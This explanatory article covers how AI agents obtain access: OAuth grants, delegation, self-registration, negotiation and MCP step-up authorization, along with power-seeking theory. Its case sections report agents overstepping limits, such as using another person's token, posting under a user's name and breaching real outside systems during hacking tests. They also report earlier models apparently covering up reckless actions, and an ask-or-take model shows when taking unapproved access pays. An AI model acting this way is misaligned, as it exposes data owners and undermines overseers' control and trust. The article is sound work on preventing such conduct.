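# How AI agents request, register for and negotiate their own access

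## How software is given access, and four ways an agent can get more

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on outside systems. It may query a database, send email, buy a plane ticket or pass part of a job to another program. Most valuable systems admit only approved people and programs, so an agent needs access before it can do much. The usual methods for giving software access date from a time when developers knew what a program would need before it ran. An agent often discovers what it needs partway through a task. It can then ask for permission, sign itself up with a new service, bargain with another agent, or use a credential that nobody gave it. Most of the technical rules for these situations are still drafts.

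On a Monday afternoon, Maya, an analyst, asks her company's reporting agent for a review of the company's customers by Tuesday, and at six she goes home. The agent reads the files it can already reach and works out that the review needs sales figures, but finds that it cannot read the sales database. The head of sales decides who may read that database.

Maya is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and gets its authority from. Her own authority is limited because it comes from the company. A *credential* is anything that proves identity or authority to a system, such as a key, a certificate or a token. An *access token* is a credential, usually short-lived, that lets its holder use a resource within stated limits. A *scope* is the named set of actions or data that the token covers, such as "read sales totals".

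An agent program is separate from the language model it uses. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two interact. The program passes its available context to the model, the model returns output that selects a tool, and the program calls the tool and passes the result back as further context. This repeats until the agent reaches a stopping condition. The program holds the credentials, and the draft forbids showing them to the model, because a model that has read a key can use or expose it, and hostile text can manipulate the model into giving it away. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet standards, later adopted this July 2026 draft (version 03) and had replaced it with the group's own draft by September.

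*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, authorization and auditability, which people often lump together as "logging in". Authentication confirms who somebody is. Authorization determines what that identity may do. Auditability lets all parties inspect claims and credentials and verify that nobody has altered them. The sales database may authenticate the reporting agent and still refuse it access because it lacks authorization. If the head of sales wants to know on Wednesday who read the customer records on Monday night, unaltered credentials alone won't tell her. The minimum record that Kasselman and colleagues require is closer to what she needs: which agent acted and for whom, what it tried to do to which resource, the decision and the time, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later revocation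 (the withdrawal of a permission or credential before it expires).

### One ordinary grant

Before OAuth, a user who wanted one online service to fetch her data from another typically gave it her password. The service then had everything the password opened. She could shut it out only by changing the password, and that shut out every other service she had given it to. OAuth is the standard by which a person lets software use an account without handing over the password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, uses the example of a website that prints photos. The user, whom the standard calls the resource owner, keeps her photos on a sharing site, the resource server. The printing site is the client. The *authorization server* is the system that decides on requests for access and issues tokens. The most familiar version of the exchange goes like this:

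1. The printing site sends the user's browser to the authorization server, along with its own client identifier, the scope it wants, and the address to which the browser should return.
2. The authorization server checks who the user is, for example by a login, and establishes whether she allows or refuses the request.
3. If she allows it, the server sends her browser back to the printing site with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
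4. The printing site presents the code to the authorization server, proves its own identity, and receives an access token.
5. The printing site shows the token to the photo site, which checks that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the photos, and then sends them.

The user's password never reaches the printing site. Using a code first lets the server send the token directly to the client instead of through the browser, where other software might pick it up. The server may grant less access than the client requested, but must then report to the client what it granted.

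*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft successor to the 2012 standard, at version 16 in September 2026, explains that under this design the authorization server evaluates its policies only when it creates a new token. After that, the resource server need only check that the token is valid, so every later use relies on the original decision. This suits a printing site, which does the same thing every time. But an agent that rewrites its plan every few minutes may be using a token that was approved for a plan it has since dropped.

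The ordinary grant is designed for a known client. Hardt has the client register with the authorization server first, typically through a web form that collects details such as its name and the addresses to which browsers should return. He does not exclude unregistered clients, but he leaves them outside the standard and warns that they need further security analysis. The grant also requires a user to be present, since step 2 needs somebody at a browser. However, OAuth also lets a client use a refresh token to obtain new access tokens after the user has left, and lets a program acting on its own behalf obtain a token with no user involved. Both depend on an earlier arrangement. The grant works best when the permissions are settled in advance. The authorization server defines the scopes, a developer picks the ones the program will need, and the user sees the same short list as everyone else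 who installs it.

### Why an agent strains the arrangement

Experts disagree somewhat about how much of this agents disrupt. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, and argue that existing standards, properly combined, cover most of what agents need. South (2025) agrees that an agent calling an outside service is fundamentally a client like any other. South's paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, was written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. South says OAuth works well when one organisation runs everything and the user waits while the agent works, but begins to fail when the agent crosses into other organisations' systems, keeps working for hours after the user has left, or finds a service that is new to both it and the user.

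South also attributes part of the difficulty to the instructions. Someone who forwards a long email thread to an agent with a one-line instruction has authorized it to do something, but the agent has to infer what, and how far its authority goes. Clicking a button in an ordinary program, by contrast, gives a clear signal that someone can check later.

Kasselman and colleagues deal with this by putting a planning step first. The agent receives a "mission", usually in plain language, and somebody or something translates it into a list of resources and the access each requires. The agent goes to the authorization server only after that. They leave the method of translation out of their draft. A good planner would probably have identified the need for the sales database before Maya left the office. It would have had more trouble predicting needs that become clear only from the data. For example,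 the sales tables may list customers by number, while their names are in the billing system. So the agent will still have to make some requests in the middle of the task, however careful the planning.

None of this requires a new kind of token. Developers used to choose the list of scopes in advance, with time for a colleague to review it. Now a model chooses it during the task, partly based on documents that strangers may have written.

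### Acting as Maya or acting for Maya

Suppose Maya is allowed to read the billing system and the agent needs to read it too. She can lend the agent her access in two ways, which look alike to her but very different from the billing system's side. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an extension of OAuth for swapping one token for another, defines both. Under *impersonation*, the agent receives rights that Maya has and, within the token's limits, nobody who receives the token can tell the agent from Maya. Under *delegation*, Maya passes the agent some of her rights, but the agent keeps its own identity and everyone understands that it acts as her representative.

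Jones and colleagues note that an impersonation token can be narrow in scope, short-lived, or valid for only one use. The token still names only the user, so if the reporting agent deletes a thousand invoices while impersonating Maya, the billing system's log shows that Maya deleted them. South reports that agents often work this way today, and that services commonly log an agent's calls in the same form as the user's own. Under delegation, the log can show that the reporting agent deleted the invoices on Maya's authority, if the token names both of them and the billing system records both names.

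Jones and colleagues also mention a party that acts directly on its own behalf, and so neither impersonates nor represents anyone. For example, a company might give its reporting agent a standing account of its own for reading the product catalogue. The company is still responsible for the agent, but the agent's access does not come from any particular user.

None of this helps with the sales database. Maya cannot lend a right that she doesn't have.

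### Four branches from the same locked door

It is now seven in the evening, and the agent still has no sales figures.

The agent can make a *permission request*, which is a request for access it lacks, decided by someone or something else. It applies to the authorization server for permission to read sales totals and states what they are for. The server sends the request to the head of sales, perhaps on her phone. She may refuse or not reply until morning, but the agent can work on the rest of the review while it waits.

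Instead of using the database, the agent can open an account with an outside data service that sells estimates of what companies spend with their suppliers. *Self-registration* is when an agent enrols itself, or a tool, with a service that had no prior record of it. The service is entitled to decide whom it admits, and Hardt lists acceptance of legal terms among the things a server may demand at registration. But the service cannot decide for Maya's company that it accepts those terms, or that customers' names may be sent outside the company in a search query. Someone at the company must already have decided both. Registration in OAuth gives a client an identifier by which the server can recognise it, but permission to read anything comes with a later grant. South warns that a service that registers every client automatically collects anonymous clients with no link to any developer or organisation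 that could be held accountable for them.

The sales department has its own agent, with which Maya's reporting agent can bargain. Maya's agent asks for individual orders, and the sales agent offers totals by region. They settle on yearly totals for each customer, without contact details, for use in this review only. *Access negotiation* is an exchange like this, in which agents settle what access one gives the other and on what terms. The sales agent makes the decision, but it can concede only what the head of sales has authorised. Each agent also needs some proof of whom it is dealing with. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent processing a claim together, where a third agent could pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent claims if there were no authentication on both sides.

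Or the agent opens an old script in a shared folder and finds a key to the sales database. It tries the key, which the database accepts because it is valid, and finishes the review by eight. This is *unauthorized acquisition*, in which an agent obtains or uses access that nobody entitled to grant it has granted.

| Act | Who decides | What entitles them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission request | A person or system other than the agent | Control of the resource, or authority from whoever controls it |
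| Self-registration | The service, on admitting the agent; the principal, on joining the service | The service's control of what it offers; the principal's power to accept terms and send data out |
| Access negotiation | The agent on the other side | Authority from its own principal over that access and those terms |
| Unauthorized acquisition | The agent alone, or someone without the right | Nothing |

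Permission request, self-registration and access negotiation are procedures, and unauthorized acquisition is a defect that can occur in any of them. Software has trouble detecting this defect, and Hardt's definition of the resource owner as an entity "capable of granting access to a protected resource" shows why. A server can check whether an account is capable of approving access. Whether the company wanted the account holder to use that power in a particular case depends on the company's rules, and the server can check only the rules that somebody has written into it.

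### Cases that test the definitions

Often no person sees the request. For example, a rule on the authorization server may let internal reporting tools read sales totals, so the server issues the token at once. Hardt allows this, saying the server can get its decision by asking the resource owner "or by establishing approval via other means". South favours such rules for routine access, with a person brought in only when a request looks unusual. The exchange still counts as a permission request because the agent didn't make the decision, which traces back to the head of sales, who approved the rule. That holds as long as the agent cannot edit the rule and describes itself truthfully. If a payroll agent gets in by calling itself a reporting tool, it has access the head of sales never agreed to. If the rule is merely too generous, an agent that asks honestly has permission even when it gets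 more than she would have liked, and it is up to her to fix the rule. This is debatable when the agent has good reason to think the rule is a mistake, since a conscientious employee in that position would mention it to somebody first.

An agent may be able to approve its own request. Some agents work by controlling the screen and, as South observes, a service can hardly tell their clicks from the user's. Suppose Maya can approve requests for the billing system, and the agent clicks "Approve" when its request appears on her computer. The record shows a request and an approval. Under the definition, however, there was no permission request, because the agent both asked and decided, and the access is unauthorized. In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues state that a confirmation inside the agent's own interface does not by itself amount to authorization, and they require the agent to tie it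 to a verifiable grant from the authorization server. This stops a button that exists only in the agent's software from authorizing access, but it helps less if Maya is still logged in to the authorization server in a browser that the agent controls, since the server may then issue a genuine grant in response to the agent's click. Approval on her phone, which Kasselman and colleagues also describe, is safer so long as the agent cannot operate the phone.

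Maya might have told the agent to click yes to whatever comes up. That instruction is in effect a very loose rule. It can cover the billing system, where she has the right to lend access, but not the sales database.

The key in the script is a harder case than it first looks, because the agent was allowed to read the shared folder. Permission to read a file is roughly permission to use the figures and text in it. A key differs because its value lies in what it opens, and permission to read a folder doesn't include permission to read a database somewhere else. Still, a developer can put a key in an agent's configuration file so that the agent will use it. If the developer had the right to give that access, an agent that uses the key is acting as intended. Whether a key in a file is a grant of access or a lapse therefore depends on who put it there and why, which people seldom write down.

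Kasselman and colleagues call static keys like this an antipattern. Such a key works for anyone who holds it, doesn't identify its user, and typically stays valid for a long time, so the database cannot distinguish the script's owner from an agent that found the script. They recommend giving each agent short-lived credentials tied to its own identity and keeping those credentials hidden from the model. In a company that does this, a stray key in an agent's context is evidence that something has gone wrong. Elsewhere, it is safer for an agent to presume that it may not use a key nobody assigned to it until someone with the authority to grant access says it may.

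In the last case, the agent follows the procedure. It asks for access to the sales database, and the request reaches a database administrator who has the technical ability to grant it but not the authority. He wants to help Maya meet her deadline, so he says yes. By the definition, this is unauthorized acquisition, which seems unfair to the agent. What the agent had reason to believe is a better test of its conduct, because an agent that asks and is misled is much less alarming than one that tries credentials until one works. But the head of sales needs the access stopped whether or not the agent acted in good faith, because somebody is reading her database without her consent. The status of the access and the conduct of the agent therefore need to be judged separately. Here the access is unauthorized, and the administrator is the one who should account for granting it.

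### Renewing a credential and widening it

An agent that runs overnight may obtain dozens of new credentials without gaining any more access, because short-lived tokens expire and it has to replace them to keep working. Kasselman and colleagues distinguish initial provisioning, in which an agent first acquires a credential bound to its identity, from rotation, in which that credential is automatically replaced before it expires. They prefer short lifetimes because a stolen credential soon becomes useless and because expiry reduces the need to revoke credentials.

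OAuth clearly distinguishes renewing access from expanding it. When a client presents a refresh token, it may ask for the same scope or a smaller one, but Hardt forbids it to ask for any scope that the resource owner did not originally grant. If the server issues a new refresh token along with the access token, it must have exactly the same scope as the old one. To get more, the client must obtain a new authorization. Someone reading the reporting agent's log can therefore ignore the number of tokens and compare what the agent could do before and after each one. Renewing "read sales totals" a hundred times gives the agent no new access. If a token adds "read individual orders", the log should show who decided to grant that access.

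A token sets how long access lasts as well as its scope, and a grant that the agent can renew indefinitely may outlive its purpose. If the head of sales gave the agent access for Tuesday's review and it is still renewing the token in March, the scope hasn't changed, but she never agreed to access in March. Renewal is routine only while the original permission stands, and each renewal is a chance to check that it does. Kasselman and colleagues use renewal to reassess the agent's software and the environment in which it runs, and the server can refuse a new credential if either has changed for the worse. Such a check would not normally detect that Maya's review is finished, so whoever makes the grant has to set an end date at the time.

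## Why an agent would seek more access than it was given

The reporting agent only needs the sales database to finish Maya's review, but that gives it a reason to seek access. The general argument is that more access makes most goals easier to reach, and a capable agent can notice this. Training that rewards finished tasks also strengthens whatever habits help finish them, including obtaining access. So agents will tend to seek more access than they have, almost regardless of their goals, unless something counteracts this tendency.

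In an early version of this argument, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) claims that without special precautions even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, try to break into other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later essay on Omohundro's website, explains that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use more money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in advanced systems "unless explicitly counteracted". That is a large qualification for an agent inside a company, because developers and administrators routinely counteract these drives with training, instructions and locked databases. The agent's behavior therefore depends on those measures as well as its drives.

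### Why more options help

An agent given access to a sales database can still do everything it could do before, because it can ignore the database. If having the access has no downside, the best result the agent can achieve is at least as good as before, whatever its goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) goes further and proves that, in certain environments, most goals make it optimal to steer towards having more options.

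Their setting is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function assigns each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. Roughly, they define the power of a state as how much reward an optimal policy can collect from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there gets 2/3 on average, and with three to choose from, it gets 3/4.

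The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose an agent must choose between two paths, and the right path leads to a copy of everything on the left, plus some further outcomes. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards on the left with those of their copies on the right makes right strictly better. Each reward function that makes left strictly better can therefore be paired with a different one that makes right strictly better, so left cannot be strictly better under most reward functions. Shutdown is an extreme case because it is a dead end with a single outcome. For an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

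The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, the right kind of symmetry between its parts, and a policy that is exactly optimal. Turner and colleagues concede that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. "Most" here means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, with every shuffle counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers instead try to pick good rewards, but add that it may still be hard to find rewards without bad incentives.

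A more basic objection is that a trained language model need not be this kind of optimiser. Training leaves a model with habits that earned reward in the past, and we can't infer those habits from a theorem about the best possible policy. A model that earned reward for asking permission in thousands of exercises may go on asking even when taking access without asking would work better. But a model could also pick up the habit of grabbing credentials this way, without calculating anything.

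The theorem also does not account for permission. Under its definition, an agent has the same power whether it gains options by asking for them or by taking them without permission, so predicting which it will do requires a different model.

### Asking or taking

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Count a finished review as 1 and a failed one as 0. Let p0 be the agent's chance of success without the sales figures and p1 its chance with them. If it asks, the head of sales approves with probability r, and asking costs c in delay and effort. If it takes the access without permission, it faces an expected penalty s. Its three choices are then worth:

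- carrying on without access: p0
- asking: p0 + r(p1 − p0) − c
- taking: p1 − s

Asking beats carrying on when r(p1 − p0) > c. Taking beats asking when s < (1 − r)(p1 − p0) + c.

Suppose p0 is 0.2, p1 is 0.9, r is 0.5 and c is 0.05. Carrying on is then worth 0.20, asking is worth 0.50 and taking is worth 0.90 − s, so taking is the best choice whenever the expected penalty, s, is below 0.40. If getting caught is as bad as failing the whole task, asking is as good as taking only when the agent expects to be caught at least 40% of the time.

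| Approval process | r | c | Taking beats asking if s is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the example | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Lenient and quick | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Strict | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

So strict or slow approval makes taking access without asking more attractive. If approval is strict or slow enough, asking stops being worthwhile, and the agent either takes access or goes without. With these numbers, it then takes access whenever s is below 0.70.

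A company that tightens its approvals after an incident may therefore make the next incident more likely, unless it also makes taking access without approval harder or less worthwhile. The head of sales shouldn't approve requests just to remove the temptation, since her refusals may be right. Answering faster is safer, because even a quick "no" lowers c. Letting the agent work on the rest of the review while it waits also lowers c. The agent can raise r by arguing its case more persuasively, whether or not the case is true.

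The penalty, s, is the weakest part of the model. An agent can't lose its job for using a stolen key, as an employee might. For an agent, s mostly represents whatever aversion to unauthorized access its training and instructions have produced, which nobody can measure directly.

### When an unsure agent gains by asking

The agent in this model treats the head of sales's decision as a matter of chance. If she refuses, it doesn't get the figures and learns nothing from her refusal. A better agent would treat her refusal as evidence that reading the database was a bad idea.

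*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an agent of this better kind. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what U is. A rational human lets the plan go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.

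As an invented example, suppose the agent thinks reading the database has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to the company and a 40% chance of being worth −1, perhaps because the figures are under a legal hold that nobody has mentioned. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Asking is worth 0.6, because the human blocks exactly the harmful cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The same reasoning shows that free information can't make a sensible decision-maker worse off on average.

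This result is fairly fragile. If the agent is certain that the access is good for the company, it learns nothing by asking, and any chance of a mistaken refusal makes asking worse than acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also concludes that an AI system will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The paper also analyses the cost of messages. In the example above, a cost of more than 0.4 would outweigh the gain from asking.

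The human also has to be a decent judge. Suppose the head of sales makes the right decision with probability q. Asking is then worth q − 0.4, which beats acting at once only if q is above 0.6. By its own reckoning, an agent that faces a tired approver who is right half the time serves the company better by going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off-switch. They derive a formula for the robot's incentive to ask, on the assumptions that its belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

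Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action responds to its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to ask when it is more uncertain or the human is more responsive, but a confident robot that expects to be overruled has reason to avoid asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original assumptions about belief and human error are typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

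Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is that their robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, look up the answer elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

Maya's agent raises two further problems. First, the game assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human. An agent that learned only to finish tasks will treat a refusal as an obstacle, so only the penalty gives it a reason to ask. Second, the game has a single human, whereas Maya wants the review and the head of sales controls the database. An agent that is unsure what Maya wants gains by asking Maya, who will tell it to go ahead. It gains by asking the head of sales only if it is also trying to serve her or the company as a whole.

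Developers can't fix this by making agents as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants delivers less value, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. Maya would soon stop using an agent that checked with her before opening each file.

### Experiments on choosing tools

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how often agents choose more authority than a task needs. They built 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including databases, business and healthcare. Each task came with six tools, three with low privileges and three with high, and any of the six could complete it. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed this. For a question about someone's calendar, for example, one tool might read only the calendar while another opens the whole workspace,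 including emails and files. The researchers made calls to the low-privilege tools fail with temporary errors, such as a dropped connection, and gave the agent up to five turns.

Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool needlessly in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Failures made the models considerably more likely to use high-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one after trying a single low-privilege tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35.

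That last figure may be a bit unfair to the model. Yang and colleagues count the third low-privilege tool as a good alternative because nobody has tried it yet, but an agent that has seen two similar tools fail has some reason to expect a third failure. In the ask-or-take model, each failure lowers the agent's estimate of p0, which widens the gap between p0 and p1 and makes more access look more valuable. An agent that has just found the sales database locked is in much the same position. All six tools were authorized, so no agent used a tool without permission. The experiment measures how readily agents use extra authority when nobody stops them, and is weaker evidence of whether they would break a rule to get it.

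Some of this overreach seems to come from agents not knowing how much privilege each tool carries. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports a follow-up that ran all 544 tasks on eight models. In one condition, each tool's description stated its privilege class and cost. This cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Irrelevant details in the same format had no such effect. On most models, however, the information mainly delayed the move to a stronger tool until the standard ones had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege necessary helped further. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a high-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

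Agents also misjudge what a request requires. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of over-privilege, describes models that assume a request about several items needs a tool that works across all resources, when they could have used a narrow tool several times. For example, an agent that has to correct ten customer records might pick the tool that can edit every record in the company.

### Cases from testing and use

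In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a case very like Maya's. His team was testing an assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, although nobody had told it to. In the model's terms, the tester had raised c. This single anecdote shows that slight pressure can be enough, though not how often this happens.

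Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes two similar cases from everyday work inside the company. In one, a user asked the model to submit a code change to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the model wasn't logged in. It found a misplaced token that it recognised as somebody else's, and used it instead of asking the user to log in. In the other, the model needed to search the company's knowledge base but had no tool for doing so. It found a token for its user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, and posted a question to a helper bot in a public channel under the user's name.

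In the GitHub case, the model plainly acquired access without authorization. The Slack case is more debatable, because Anthropic had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer and the account belonged to the person it was working for. But permission to use someone's computer doesn't obviously include permission to speak in public as that person.

Anthropic also ran an automated monitor over about 10% of the model's actions in its coding tool during internal testing. The monitor occasionally detected further incidents, including some where the model used overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Changing the prompt fixed some of the excess initiative in coding but didn't reduce it when the model operated a computer through the screen.

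Later models show the same tendency. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's card for that model as saying that it took reckless measures in rare cases when users set it difficult tasks, and that earlier versions sometimes seemed to cover these up. Anthropic has since given the example of Mythos Preview searching for user credentials. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and that Anthropic considers the final model greatly improved but not entirely free of the problem. Anthropic also reports signs inside a later model, Claude Mythos 5, that it is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. If so, giving the model better information about the rules won't be enough to prevent such actions.

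The most serious incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then used a security company's credentials to get into the company's live database. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident from its testing of Mythos 5.

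To investigate, Anthropic re-ran the models from points within the incidents, editing what they had just seen. Mythos 5 had kept describing the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the original run had clearly said so for about 1% of its actions. Adding signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge the possibility, but barely changed what it did. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. Under the ask-or-take model, a rule should affect the agent's choice just as much three turns later, but Mythos 5 behaved more as if it tended to continue what it was already doing. This fits the objection that trained models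 need not be consistent optimisers.

The models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards of the released products, so their behaviour may not predict how an agent that writes customer reviews would act. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, though it has engaged METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

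Another of Anthropic's tests drew on parts of the attack in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In others, the agent couldn't finish its task without probing or breaking the boundary of the closed environment it ran in. Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to leave that environment or to act against systems outside the exercise. Some of this would be expected from the instrumental argument, since an agent could finish those tasks only by going beyond its access.

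The evidence on training is more mixed. Anthropic says it is removing training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. But when it investigated Mythos 5's slanted reasoning, it found no single cause, and such reasoning hadn't become more common during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful behaviour. Adding more alignment exercises to that stage made it less common. Rewards for finished tasks may well encourage reckless behaviour, but Anthropic's investigation doesn't establish that they caused Mythos 5's slanted reasoning.

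### Helpfulness, misreading and access for its own sake

Most of these cases look like helpful overreach, in which an agent exceeds its authority to finish a job it was given. Vuppala's assistant had been told about a deadline, and Opus 4.6 knowingly used somebody else's token to submit a code change for a user. Faster approvals, stronger training against taking access that wasn't granted, and recent reminders should all help, though the results for Mythos 5 suggest that reminders lose their effect quickly.

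Other cases involve misread instructions. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An agent like this mainly needs clearer information about what it may do.

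An agent that pursued access for its own sake would collect permissions its task didn't need, or keep them after the task was over. None of these cases clearly shows this, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. The needless use of powerful tools comes closest, but an agent that expected a stronger tool to be more reliable would make the same choice. The instrumental argument doesn't require an agent to value access for its own sake. Omohundro's robot wants money only because money helps it play chess. An agent with a long-running or open-ended goal could accumulate access for a similar reason, and short tests with a single task are a poor way to check for this.

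If Maya's agent uses the key from the old script, what it does next can help the head of sales understand why. If the agent thought that permission to read the folder included the database, telling it otherwise should be enough to stop it. An overreaching agent might stop, then return to the database as the deadline approaches. It would be more worrying if the agent were still reading the database a week after delivering the review. Vuppala argues that an application should refuse an unauthorized call whatever prompted it, and he is right about the database, since her customers' records are equally exposed in each case. The developer repairing the agent still needs to know the reason, because a clearer instruction would fix a misunderstanding but do little in the other two cases.

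## Asking for permission in the middle of a task

Suppose the agent leaves the key in the old script alone and asks for access instead. The exchange might go like this:

1. The agent calls the tool that reads the sales database. Its current token only lets it see which tables exist.
2. The tool refuses and replies that reading the figures requires the scope "sales.totals.read".
3. The agent asks the authorization server for that scope and explains what it wants to read and why.
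4. The server checks the company's rules, which let reporting tools read sales totals if the head of sales agrees.
5. The server notifies the head of sales on her phone. She reads the request and approves it.
6. The server issues an access token that covers the totals until noon on Tuesday, and the agent repeats its original call with the new token.

OAuth works well for refusing an agent's request and for issuing a new token. Between those steps, somebody who wasn't there at the start of the task has to understand what the agent wants, and OAuth helps much less with that.

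### What the refusal tells the agent

Since 2012, OAuth has had a standard error for tokens that are valid but too narrow. The resource server returns "insufficient scope" and can name the scope required. Agents meet this error more often than ordinary programs do, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used protocol that connects AI applications to outside tools and data, defines a procedure for handling it.

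In MCP, programs called MCP servers offer the tools. Under the November 2025 version of the protocol, a server that receives a token without the scopes an operation needs should return an error that lists those scopes. The AI application should then get a new token with them and try again, which MCP calls step-up authorization. It should give up after a few attempts and keep track of failures so that it doesn't keep making the same request. An application acting on its own behalf may instead stop at the first refusal. The protocol changes often, so later versions may differ.

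Step-up authorization works best when the user is at her computer, because the application can open a browser window where she can approve the request. Maya is at home at seven in the evening, and she couldn't approve access to the sales database anyway.

*Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), which the identity-software company SpruceID sent to the US standards agency NIST, criticises MCP because its permissions are often under-specified and because its reliance on OAuth creates needless overhead if a human has to approve a new connection for each interaction. A rule on the authorization server can avoid that overhead by approving routine requests. The under-specified permissions are harder to fix because each MCP server defines its own scopes. If a server has only one scope, called "access", its refusal can't direct the agent to a narrower one.

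*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a different kind of refusal, in which the resource returns a signed description of the missing access. Dick Hardt also edited the 2012 OAuth standard, but AAuth is a separate protocol designed for agents, and is still an individual draft, at version 11 in September 2026. The agent passes the signed description to the server that handles its requests, and can't change the wording without breaking the signature. The resource can also hold the call instead of refusing it, and carry it out once the agent returns with the right token. It then keeps the result, so that an agent that loses the reply to a dropped connection can ask again without repeating the action. This matters much more for paying an invoice than for reading sales totals.

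### Whose access the agent is asking for

The request must also establish whose access the agent will use. In Kasselman and colleagues' design, an agent acting for a user sends the user through the ordinary OAuth grant. The resulting token identifies both the user and the agent, and the resource server must take both into account. An agent acting on its own behalf proves its identity to the authorization server and receives a token without involving a user.

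*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts this framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement that identifies the agent, and the agent exchanges it for a token at the authorization server that protects the resource. That server establishes trust in the platform's signing system once, rather than for each agent.

Maya's case doesn't quite fit either pattern. If the head of sales gives access to the agent itself, anyone who can use the reporting agent may be able to get sales figures out of it, including people the head of sales would have turned down. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a trusted program to use its privileges for the wrong party. If she gives access to Maya, who lends it to the agent, Maya may still be able to read the database after the review ends. If she lends the agent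 her own access, the database's log will make it look as if the agent was working for her.

The best result is probably a token that identifies the agent and Maya, covers only the yearly totals, and expires on Tuesday. OAuth can express this. But the database would normally check Maya's permissions, which don't include sales figures, so the company has to write a rule that lets the head of sales approve this one exception.

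### The contents of a good request

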